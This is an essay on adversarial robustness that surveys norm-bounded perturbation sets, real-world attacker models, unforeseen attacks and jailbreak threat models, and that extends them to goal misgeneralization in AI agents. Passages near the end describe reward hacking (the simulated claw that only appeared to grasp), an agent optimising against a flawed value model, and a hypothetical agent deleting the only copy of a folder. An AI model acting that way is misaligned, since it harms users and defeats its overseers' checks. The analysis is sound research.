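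A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly stable, because no change can alter its answer, but it is useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) describes a more realistic case, a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, depending on which side of 0.5 it falls. This makes the classifier highly robust under L_∞, because the rounding removes most small changes. But the rounding can also remove strokes that a person can plainly see, so that a 4 and a 1 become the same picture before the network receives them.

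The same paper shows why choosing a better ε may not help. It compares two changes to a photograph of a tennis ball. One is nearly invisible and has an L_2 norm of 24.3, while the other replaces the ball with a strawberry and has a norm of only 23.2. Any L_2 ball around the photograph that is large enough to include the harmless change therefore also includes the strawberry. Setting ε at 24.3 trains the model to call the strawberry a tennis ball, and setting it below 23.2 to avoid this leaves the model free to err on the harmless picture.

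*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states the dilemma generally. Each picture has a smallest change, measured by the norm, that alters its correct label. If even one change that preserves the label has a larger norm than that, any ε large enough to protect against all label-preserving changes also covers one that alters the label.

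Some norms are better than others at separating changes that preserve a label from changes that don't. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found a 7 and a 9 in MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in L_2. Changing all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.3 moves it 8.4 in L_2, so the 9 is closer to the original 7 than the noisy copy is. In L_∞ the noisy copy is closer, at a distance of 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the 9. This made L_∞ seem fairly safe for digits, where researchers commonly set ε at 0.3 or even 0.4.

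Tramèr and colleagues tested those limits by reversing the usual attack and looking for small changes that would alter what a person sees. For a given 8, their program searched the training digits of other classes for the closest match, perhaps a 3, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then copied over only the groups of pixels needed to turn the 8 into a 3. Successful changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Under L_∞, the program instead blended the digit towards one of another class as far as the limit allowed. One author also altered 50 digits by hand.

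Forty people then labelled the modified digits, mixed with unmodified ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of viewers agreed on a new label. The L_0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. The automatic L_∞ attack succeeded on 21 percent at ε = 0.3 and 37 percent at ε = 0.4, while handmade changes at ε = 0.4 succeeded 88 percent of the time. So at ε = 0.4, a person altering a digit by hand can usually change its correct label while staying within the limit.

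Robust models did worse than an ordinary network on the digits that people had relabelled. On digits from the L_0 attack, an ordinary network matched the new human label 80 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a network adversarially trained under L_2. On digits changed within an L_∞ limit of 0.3, the ordinary network matched 33 percent of the new labels and a network trained under that same limit matched none. The L_∞ comparison depends partly on the choice of ordinary network, since the one in Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier experiment also scored zero. A series of models that Tramèr and colleagues trained at increasing values of ε is more persuasive. Agreement with the human labels fell as ε rose, and even models trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than a network with no defence.

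Even a mathematically correct certificate doesn't protect against this failure, because it guarantees that the model's answer stays the same in places where the correct answer changes. One published model was proven to have at least 87 percent accuracy on MNIST under any L_∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that limit, it returned the original label 96 percent of the time, roughly as the proof implies. But it agreed with the human viewers on only 63 percent of those examples, and on 12 percent of the handmade ones.

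Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem because MNIST is unusually tidy, with digits that are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. The test set may therefore contain none of the in-between pictures on which an overly stable model fails. Such a model can also score well by using crude patterns. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains so under L_∞ changes of 0.4, though it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. When Tramèr and colleagues added rotated and shifted digits to the training data, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained at large ε still did worse than the undefended network.

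### Attack pictures that no longer show their original class

CIFAR-10 photographs are more varied than digits, and the usual limit of 8/255 is far smaller than 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues concede that the trade-off is not yet apparent on natural images, which they attribute to the models' weak robustness. But they cite work in which L_∞ changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is a valid ImageNet class. They also question defences that aim for robustness at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, a size at which changes can move a picture from one class towards another.

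Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found signs that attacks within the usual limit can make a picture's label wrong. They built the network that leads the CIFAR-10 ranking and projected how far larger models and more data could raise robust accuracy. To explain the predicted ceiling, they asked people to label the AutoAttack pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90 percent, because some attacks had produced pictures that no longer matched their original labels.

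The human test was small, so the 90 percent figure is rough. If it is about right, a model that scored 100 percent on this benchmark would be wrong, by human standards, on about a tenth of the attack pictures. Most of the current model's failures would still be real, since its score of 73.71 percent is well below 90. The assumption that the label stays the same is therefore good enough to expose the weakness of today's networks, but it would mislead developers who tried to raise a model's score above about 90 percent.

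### Learning a better distance

These criticisms of L_p norms may not apply to a better distance, but formulas written by hand have not supplied one. Sharif and colleagues tried SSIM, a similarity score that reaches its maximum of 1 for identical pictures, on a portrait of the actress Judi Dench. Replacing her face with Daniel Craig's gave a score of 0.95, while adding noise to the original gave only 0.87. The slightly moved horse scored just 0.36.

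A learned distance uses a neural network to measure how similar two pictures are. The best-known one, LPIPS, runs both pictures through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the activity in its internal layers. Pictures that produce similar activity count as close, even if their pixels differ. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) note in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* that an extensive human study supports LPIPS as a measure of similarity.

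Jordan and colleagues used LPIPS and SSIM, two measures of perceptual similarity, to compare different kinds of attack on one scale. They combined pixel noise with small rotations, shifts and local distortions, and found that the combinations fooled networks far more often than single attacks that changed the image equally by these measures. They also proved that, for nearly all real images, combining noise and distortion can produce images that neither can produce alone. Adversarial training helped only against the kinds of change used in training, so a list of known changes was a poor substitute for the full set of changes people can't see.

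Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi tried to train against that full set in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Their perturbation set contains every picture within a fixed distance of the original, using a learned measure of distance calculated in the same way as LPIPS. In their tests with human viewers, this distance tracked people's judgements of whether a change was visible. They trained classifiers on the worst pictures an attack could find within the set, and tested the classifiers against five kinds of attack not used in training: L_2, L_∞, spatial distortion, recolouring and changes based on JPEG compression. When a picture counted as correct only if a model labelled it correctly under all five attacks, their method was more than twice as accurate as the next best model.

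This is good evidence that a perturbation set closer to human vision yields broader robustness. But the distance now comes from a neural network, which may have adversarial examples too, such as two pictures that look different to people but produce similar internal activity. The set is also harder to search than a cube of pixel values, and the proof behind randomized smoothing, which covers an L_2 ball, does not apply to it.

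A general resemblance to human vision also doesn't seem to bring much robustness by itself. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 benchmarks, including measures of how closely the models match human behaviour and brain activity. Models' average alignment with people correlated only weakly overall with their robustness under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack works within norm balls, so the result is weaker evidence about the unseen changes that a learned distance is supposed to capture.

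Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for any picture, every other picture of the same class is closer than every picture of a different class. They proved that such a distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a classifier could store one labelled example per class and label every new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between pictures with the same label and 1 between all others.

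The proof does not rule out a useful approximation. An aligned distance must sort all possible pictures correctly, but a perturbation set only needs a region around each starting picture where the correct label stays the same. A cautious developer can make that region small, but this leaves out many harmless changes. Enlarging it without admitting harmful changes requires more of the knowledge that the classifier was supposed to learn.

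## Whether real attackers are limited to small changes

The defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed claim to improve security, and some describe small changes to an input as a great danger to commercial systems. Gilmer and colleagues compared the standard rules with what attackers of real products want and can do. They argue that real attackers rarely have to hide their changes from people. If so, even a perfect measure of what people can see would rarely describe the limits on real attackers.

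### Five kinds of attacker

Their classification depends on whether the attacker chooses the starting point and on what must still be true of the input after the attack. The table lists the five categories, starting with the most restricted.

| Category | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
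| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would accept as a real input | A banned visitor wears a disguise to get past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or does the required job | A spammer sends any message that delivers the advertisement |
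| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate has to start from a particular match because that is the one the audience wants to see. But viewers will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, so the changes can be large and obvious. The banned visitor has to get past guards as well as cameras, but the guards don't know who is banned, so the disguise can look like someone else's face as long as it looks real.

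A spammer may create a message from scratch instead of altering an existing one. Gilmer and colleagues reprint one such message, an advertisement made as an image to get past a filter. Malware can also be written from scratch.

As with malware, the correct answer often stays the same because of what the attacker wants. A pirate has no use for a stream that no longer shows the match, so the defender knows that every useful version is still pirated, however much it differs from the original. But the defender has no formula for identifying the useful versions, and Gilmer and colleagues concede that no obvious function can determine whether a change preserves content.

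"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes indistinguishable from the original. A subtle attack can be easier to deny or take longer to discover. But an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can make a more visible one or choose a different starting point.

### The stop sign

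Papers on small changes often use the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Other researchers had already fooled a classifier with altered physical signs, but the alterations were obvious.

An attacker who wants cars to crash at a certain intersection doesn't need the sign there to look normal. Designing a subtle sticker takes expertise in machine learning, and the sticker may fail against the system in an actual car, or when the light or viewing angle changes. Knocking the sign over takes no such expertise and works in any light and from any angle. The attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign.

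A more robust classifier does not help when a stop sign has been knocked over. Wind also blows signs over, some intersections lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts that show road signs. The designers of a self-driving car therefore have to make it safe even when it fails to detect a stop sign, which also gives some protection against attacks that put stickers on signs. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier would be an improvement if it resisted tiny changes but misread ordinary signs more often. Carlini and colleagues add that few attackers would have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

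Gilmer and colleagues find similar problems with other common examples:

- A driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. But people may review the photographs, and a mistaken ticket can be challenged in court. A spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs, or some fake mud, would defeat human reviewers as well.
- A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the picture with the transaction would soon reverse it, so ordinary forgery may work better.
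- An intruder might wear patterned glasses that make a face-recognition system see an authorised person. If a guard is also watching, a good prosthetic mask that fools both is the better choice.

### Errors that need no change

An attacker may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures and waits for a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable, because every one made some errors on unaltered pictures. Many of the defences made networks more vulnerable to this attack by increasing the number of such errors. For example, Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network made more than twice as many after adversarial training as after ordinary training.

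Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, disagreed with this part. He argued that the overall number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. For example, an undefended network misclassifies most of the pictures that the one-step attack produces, even though these are only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures.

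He suggested choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. The paper illustrates this with three models tested on ordinary pictures and under a norm-bounded attack. One defended model is better than the undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1 percent of the time. The other defended model is never the best choice.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the norm but preserve the image's content. They used Mądry and colleagues' network for MNIST digits, which nobody had broken under its stated limit of 0.3 in L_∞. Their attack left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone but could change the rest of the background without limit. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It used no information about the network's weights,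 design or training data, and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

A larger ε would not have helped, because a norm ball big enough to contain the background changes would also contain images of other digits.

### The norm ball as a minimum standard

Carlini and colleagues defend robustness inside the norm ball as a minimum standard, necessary but not sufficient against a realistic attacker. This holds if a real attacker can make every change in the ball and others too, because any change in the ball that makes the model fail is then also available to that attacker.

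Besides improving security, researchers study defences to estimate worst cases and to measure how far machines are from human abilities. An adversary can often reduce a network with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, which suggests that the network makes decisions very differently from a person. Neither estimating worst cases nor comparing machines with people requires a real attacker who makes invisible changes.

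In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson, who had worked on adversarial examples at Google Brain, wrote that machine-learning experts usually know the difference between an unsolved research problem and a real-world threat, but that journalists and policymakers often miss it. Small changes to images can be an important unsolved problem even if no attacker would use them. Carlini similarly said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the cat a classifier labels "guacamole" is not a real threat but reveals something fundamental about all machine-learning models.

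Gilmer and colleagues would largely agree. They recommend that researchers either study realistic attackers or justify work on small changes on grounds other than security. Goodfellow and his co-authors had introduced norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, that hadn't happened by 2018. The best defences essentially optimised the norm-bounded measure directly, and did not seem to work under other threat models.

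### Attacks that the defender did not train on

Gilmer and colleagues suggested measuring how far robustness carries over by training a model on some kinds of change and testing it on others. Kang, Sun and colleagues built such a test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack, using a hundred of ImageNet's classes. They then tested the models trained only on L_∞ or L_2 changes against six attacks that were not in their training: L_1 changes, elastic warping, changes to an image's compressed JPEG form, and simulated fog, snow and patterned noise. For each attack, a search chose the settings that did the most damage, such as the brightness of each snowflake.

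Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compared each model's accuracy under an attack with that of the best models trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the accuracies are equal. The unforeseen score is the model's average score over the six attacks.

| Largest L_∞ change in training (brightness steps) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | L_∞ score | Unforeseen score |
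|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate L_∞ training tripled the unforeseen score, so some robustness carried over. But beyond eight steps the unforeseen score fell, even though the L_∞ score was higher than before. A developer who looked only at the L_∞ score would have chosen the model trained at 16 steps, although the one trained at four did better against unfamiliar attacks and on ordinary pictures.

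Training on L_2 changes worked better, scoring 50.7 against unforeseen attacks. Training on both L_2 and L_∞ changes took twice as much computing but raised the score only to 50.9. Both scores were far below those of models tested against the specific attacks they were trained on, which scored above 80.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the test in a 2023 revision of the paper. They built 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and used eight for the main score, including one that overlays rings like those in wood and one that covers the picture with coloured polygons. Each attack has adjustable settings, and a norm limits how far the attacker can move them. The test therefore still uses a norm ball, but it contains the distortion's settings instead of pixel values, and the attacker can still search it with PGD. A small change in the settings does not guarantee that a picture keeps its meaning,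 so the team checked with human viewers that the standard strength preserved it.

On the full ImageNet dataset, an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used network, averaged 1.6 percent accuracy under the eight attacks. L_∞ adversarial training raised this to 10.0 percent and L_2 adversarial training to 13.9 percent, but both lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1 percent to about 55 percent. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network, averaged 19.2 percent without adversarial training, but its accuracy under an ordinary L_∞ attack was 0.0 percent.

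Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that norm-bounded robustness "is not necessary for unforeseen robustness". This is compatible with Carlini and colleagues' minimum-standard argument because the two claims are about different attackers. As that argument implies, someone who can make small pixel changes as well as the eight distortions would defeat ConvNeXt-V2-large every time. But the result shows that L_∞ accuracy can rank two models in the wrong order for an attacker who uses other methods. DINOv2, the best network in the comparison, reached only 27.7 percent without adversarial training, and an adversarially trained network was close behind at 25.8 percent.

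### Removing the limit

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which the attacker can submit any picture. The task, telling birds from bicycles, is deliberately easy. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker gets the model's full code and weights, and wins by finding one clear picture of a bird that the model confidently calls a bicycle, or the reverse.

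An attack that doesn't start from an existing picture has no label to carry over, so people have to look at every attack. A picture counts only if all the human judges agree that it obviously shows a bird or a bicycle. This rule excludes ambiguous pictures, such as one halfway between the two, without any measure of distance.

A model could avoid all mistakes by always abstaining, so the rules require it to answer correctly on at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures. It may abstain on anything else. A single confident error would break a defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days of attacks would win half the prize money. Brown and colleagues also proposed a warm-up round with three fixed attacks, to find out first whether any model could withstand those. The paper sets out the design and has no contest results.

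The contest shows that a robustness claim can be refutable without a norm ball, but it gives up much of the ball's convenience. Because people had to judge the attacks, the organisers planned to accept at most ten a day from each team. There was also no defined set of inputs that anyone could search to prove a model robust. Ninety days without a failure would be evidence about the attackers' efforts as well as about the model.

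### What attackers have been found to do

These proposals widen the rules but don't establish which attacks are common. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence in the records of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The system uses several image classifiers to compare logos and other visual features. In July 2022 it couldn't confidently classify 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted sites, and sent them to human analysts.

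Two members of the team reviewed about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data. Among the 100, they counted 25 pages that altered the style of the company's name, 23 with a blurred logo, 20 with cropping and 16 with no company name. Some pages combined several tricks. Many of the changes are easy to see, and phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

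Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that these tactics probably did not come from gradient calculations, but acknowledged that they couldn't be certain without asking the attackers. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would not include any attack that the detector confidently classified as safe. The study is good evidence that crude, visible changes are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

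In a 2021 phishing contest, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them, while the pages still looked the same on screen. Four teams succeeded completely. The changes had to be invisible to a person viewing the page, but the rules put no limit on how much of the code could change, so contestants were not restricted to perturbations with a small norm.

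The winners needed only 320 queries to the detectors, compared with 9,982 for the fourth-placed team. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the resources an attack requires, but that number leaves out human effort. The winning attack took two specialists 42 days, whereas the fourth team had automated its queries and probably put in little work.

A real attacker also has to get past more than a classifier. At Facebook, spam has to pass defences against automated activity, then checks for fake or stolen accounts, then checks for unusual behaviour, before a classifier examines the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped the spam, which makes it hard to improve an attack by trial and error.

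Research papers rarely tested such systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63 percent used images as test material, and only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems. In a talk, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack real systems under realistic threat models, and said that for malware "Lp perturbations don't matter".

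Later work has not refuted this, but it has made the claim about gradients look less important. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. It also considers an attacker without gradients, who could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This would be a less efficient version of the same search, so an attacker without gradients could still do harm. Whether attackers compute gradients is also a separate question from whether they keep their changes small.

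For network intrusion detection systems, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model more practical. It also notes that the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely. This weakens the minimum-standard argument outside images, because a norm ball around a record of network traffic may contain combinations of values that no real traffic could produce, and an intruder couldn't exploit a detector that fails only on those.

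## What a perturbation set requires, tested on goals

Some critics object that norm balls contain images whose correct label differs from the original's, and others that real attackers don't stay inside them. Either objection could be right without the other, because a perturbation set has to meet several requirements at once. An equivalent for misaligned goals would have to meet the same requirements.

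### Four requirements

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, informally define the perturbation set of an example as everything that counts as equivalent to it. Such a set supports a useful test only if researchers have four things:

- a starting point whose correct answer they know
- a distance, or some other rule, that decides which changed versions belong to the set
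- label preservation, so that the answer for the starting point is right for everything else in the set
- a reason to care about failures in this set in particular

Image researchers had starting points to perturb, because people had already labelled the photographs in the standard collections. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) explain that if a tester knows the original shows a cat, a single run on an altered copy is enough to expose a failure. Without a labelled original, the tester has to find two nearby pictures that get different answers, and still won't know which answer is wrong.

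Using only starting points with clear labels also avoids the problem of a 3 turning into an 8 through a chain of imperceptible changes. Boetius and Leue note that if a network's answer must stay constant within the ball around each possible picture, the network must give the same answer to all pictures.

The choice of distance was a compromise. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) observes that researchers usually care about natural or imperceptible changes but often settle for norm balls, partly because their training methods need a set they can write down explicitly. With norm balls, label preservation held fairly well for photographs at 8/255 but failed for digits at larger limits. The reason to care was the most disputed of the four requirements. Gilmer and colleagues rejected the usual security justification, but the norm ball could still serve as a minimum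 standard and a scientific puzzle.

Even an imperfect perturbation set was valuable because nobody has a formula for "this picture contains a cat". Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. A labelled photograph with a ball around it is a partial substitute, since it gives the right answer for every picture in the ball without defining "cat". Nobody has a formula for good conduct either, so a similar substitute would be very useful in alignment.

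### Changed situations and changed goals

A perturbation set for goals could consist of changed versions of a situation in which the system behaves well. The developer would keep the system fixed and check whether it still behaves acceptably in every version. Moving the coin in CoinRun was one such change.

The set could also consist of goals close to the intended goal, which is usually written as a reward function. The test is whether a system that pursued any goal in the set would still perform well on the intended one. In CoinRun, "reach the end of the level" is a changed version of "collect the coin".

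A set of changed situations can expose a misaligned goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, had already learned the wrong goal before anyone moved the coin, and the move only revealed it. A set of changed goals would instead show how far a goal can depart from the intended one before the difference matters.

For changed goals, the starting point is the reward the designers want, which they can write down for a game but not for a general assistant. Researchers have proposed several distances between reward functions, but it is less clear why the nearby goals matter. The CoinRun agent learned to "go right", which is not a slight variation on the intended goal, "get the coin". The distance between these goals is zero when measured only on the training levels, but they lead to very different behaviour on levels where the coin is placed at random. The goals that training might plausibly produce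 need not form a ball around the intended one.

A developer could also start from the trained model and limit how far its outputs or weights may move. That would bound the change to the system, but not necessarily the change to its goal.

### Matching answers and forbidden conduct

Let f be a classifier and S(x) the perturbation set around a picture x. Robustness then requires:

for every labelled picture (x, y) in the test set, and every x′ in S(x): f(x′) = y

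Seshia and colleagues write a more general version using T(x), the set of outputs the attacker wants. If the change δ is small enough, f(x + δ) must not be in T(x). The forbidden outputs depend on the starting picture, so for a photograph of a cat, T(x) contains every label except "cat". The formula needs a limit on δ because a large enough change would turn the cat into a dog and make "dog" correct.

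Many safety requirements lack this dependence. If an AI system must never give instructions for building explosives, the set of forbidden outputs, H, is the same for every input:

for every input x: f(x) is not in H

This formula has no starting point or distance. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *Position* to explain why research on jailbreaks, texts that get a language model past its safeguards, has no standard limit on the attacker. With images, swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers needed a norm to keep the picture looking similar. With jailbreaks, the harmful output should never occur, whatever the input was, so there is no obvious ball to use.

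A fixed list of forbidden outputs makes two of the four requirements unnecessary. The tester does not need a starting point, and label preservation holds in any perturbation set, because instructions for explosives are wrong whatever the prompt. But this also removes the usual reason for preferring one set to another. Rando and colleagues mention that researchers could limit jailbreaks to prefixes of a fixed length, or to bounded changes to a sentence. Such a rule would make the search finite and let researchers compare defences, but the choice of length would be arbitrary, because the harm does not change when the prefix becomes one word longer.

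If every input is allowed and any that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, then asking the model to repeat a harmful passage supplied by the attacker also counts. Rando and colleagues regard such an attack as trivial because it reveals no meaningful new weakness, and they see no universal standard for which inputs should count.

Some researchers think that "never do this" is an easier requirement than robustness. An image classifier has to recognise guacamole when it is there and not mistake a cat for it, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in all contexts. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same dangerous knowledge, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Their reply is about how to define H, so it is strongest where the harm is vague. Seshia and colleagues give an example where the definition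 is precise. An automatic braking system must keep a minimum distance from every obstacle while the car is moving, and an engineer can look for violations in any situation, without a labelled starting point.

Researchers can also work with a vague H if people do the judging. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes a classifier trained to detect injuries in story continuations. People wrote examples to fool it, software paraphrased earlier successful attacks, and people rewrote further examples with a tool. The developers then trained the classifier on the failures these attacks found. These methods don't require a distance, but they don't cover a defined set, so whether further failures turn up depends on how well the attackers search.

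Much misaligned conduct also fits no fixed list of outputs. Deleting a file may be exactly what the user wants or a serious harm. A requirement that covers such cases has to forbid combinations of situation and action:

for every situation x: the pair (x, f(x)) is not in H

Someone now has to judge each situation separately, which label preservation made unnecessary for images. A perturbation set would again be useful if one existed.

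### An agent that frees disk space

Suppose a user tells an AI agent, "The disk is nearly full. Please clear out old files to free some space." The agent finds a large folder of exports that nobody has opened for five years. Assume that deleting the folder is right here.

One possible distance is the number of words someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one situation into another. The user might have written "We have almost no storage left, so delete anything outdated." No word is the same, but the agent should still delete the folder. If the request stayed the same but the folder contained a note saying "This is the only copy," the agent should leave the folder alone and ask.

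| Change | Distance in words | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| The user rewords the whole request | 14 | Still delete the folder |
| The folder contains a new note, "This is the only copy." | 5 | Leave the folder and ask |
| An existing note, "This is not the only copy.", loses the word "not" | 1 | Leave the folder and ask |

A ball large enough to include the reworded request also includes the new note. The same problem arose with the tennis ball and the strawberry, but it is worse here. If the folder already contains the note with "not" in it, any ball with a radius of one word or more includes a situation in which deletion is wrong. A smaller ball contains only the starting situation, so it is useless as a test.

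Norms work better for photographs because replacing one object with another usually takes a large total change in pixel values. In a written situation, changing one word can change the right action. Further edits can change it back, so the right action does not simply change once at some distance and stay changed. If the note continues "Copied to the server on Monday", for example, deletion may be right after all.

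An agent that deletes the folder despite the note may have overlooked the note, or it may care only about free space. A reward function that counts only the gigabytes freed gives the same verdicts as the intended one on every machine where all the old files have copies elsewhere. The note makes a good test because it creates a situation in which the two reward functions give different verdicts. For the same reason, the verdict from the original situation doesn't carry over to the new one.

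### When the optimiser is the attacker

The commenter on Davis's essay doubted that a judgement of how good a situation is could carry over to nearby situations the way an image label does. The disk example supports this, at least for a distance measured in words. Judging each situation separately also takes more work than labelling a picture. Rando and colleagues point out that even people have trouble judging harm without expert knowledge, for example when deciding whether bomb instructions would work. Researchers often use a language model as the judge instead, but attackers may be able to fool it too.

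The comment also raised the question of who the attacker is. Suppose a developer trains a network V to score how good a situation is, and an agent then chooses the actions that lead to the highest score. The agent searches for inputs that raise V's output, much as an attacker searches for pixel values that raise a classifier's loss. If V rates some bad situation too highly, a thorough search will tend to find it, even though nobody is trying to fool V. Training exploited a similar error by human raters when it produced the simulated claw that only appeared to grasp the ball. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when people optimise for it.

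In this search, the allowed changes are all the situations the agent can bring about. The agent will actually choose from this set, which is a strong reason to care about it, arguably stronger than any reason to care about the norm ball. But the set contains both good and bad situations, so a change within it may not preserve the label. The set also grows as the agent becomes more capable, perhaps without limit, as the commenter warned.

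Gilmer and colleagues think a useful threat model should be non-trivial, meaning that neither side has a practical strategy that always succeeds. An optimiser that can reach every situation seems to violate this condition, because it will succeed if V makes a serious error anywhere. Most agents are far more limited. The disk agent can only run commands on one machine, and its owner could restrict it to a single folder. Limits on permissions therefore bound the search, but someone still has to determine the right verdict for each situation within those bounds.

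It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker commits to a method first, because the defender can then collect samples and train on them. Usually, though, the developer fixes V first and the agent then optimises against it. The developer can retrain V on the situations the agent found and let the agent search again, which is close to adversarial training. With images, each new example takes its label from the starting picture, but people have to judge the new situations for V, and a capable agent may produce ones that they find hard to judge.

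### A distance that depends on values

A better measure of distance than counting words might put the reworded request close to the original and the note far from the original, but it would have to give more weight to differences that matter. Which differences matter depends on what the user values, so anyone who defines the distance has to answer part of the question it was supposed to help with.

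An agent that deletes ten thousand temporary files changes a machine far more, by number of files or by gigabytes, than one that deletes the only copy of a family photograph. A distance that ranks the loss of the photograph as the larger change has to reflect what each file is worth to its owner. Designers who want an agent to have as little effect on the world as possible face the same difficulty, because they need a distance between states of the world, and no neutral count will separate trivial effects from serious ones. Reducing alignment to the choice of a distance may therefore feel like progress without solving the hard part, which is working out how much each change matters.

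Tramèr and colleagues similarly proved for images that a distance that always separates the classes correctly is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. The equivalent for conduct would be a distance that puts every situation closer to others with the same right action than to any with a different one. With such a distance and one judged example for each right action, a developer could look up the right action in any situation. But people mostly agree about whether a picture shows a cat, and they agree less about values. For example, one user would rather lose an old photograph than have the machine stop working, and another would not.

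As with images, though, a perturbation set only needs to be right around its starting points. A cautious developer could restrict it to changes that almost everyone considers irrelevant, such as the order in which the files are listed. Calling a change irrelevant takes some judgement about values, but not a complete theory of them. The restricted set would miss the agent that ignores the note, because adding a note is a relevant change.

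### Learned sets and sets without a distance

One reply to these objections is that nobody needs to write the distance down. Face-recognition systems rely on learned distances between pictures of faces, and no engineer could have specified those by hand. Perhaps a network trained on enough human judgements could learn which differences between situations matter.

Wong and Kolter built something close to this for images. They collected pairs of pictures in which one was a changed version of the other, such as the same room under different lighting. From these pairs they trained a generator g, a network that takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z and produces a changed picture. Their perturbation set is

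S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The norm limits the numbers in z instead of the changes to the pixels, so an attack can search the set in the usual way, even without a formula for lighting. The generator produced meaningful lighting changes for scenes that were not in its training data. Wong and Kolter used the set to train models that divide a picture into labelled regions, and obtained certificates of robustness to changes within the learned set.

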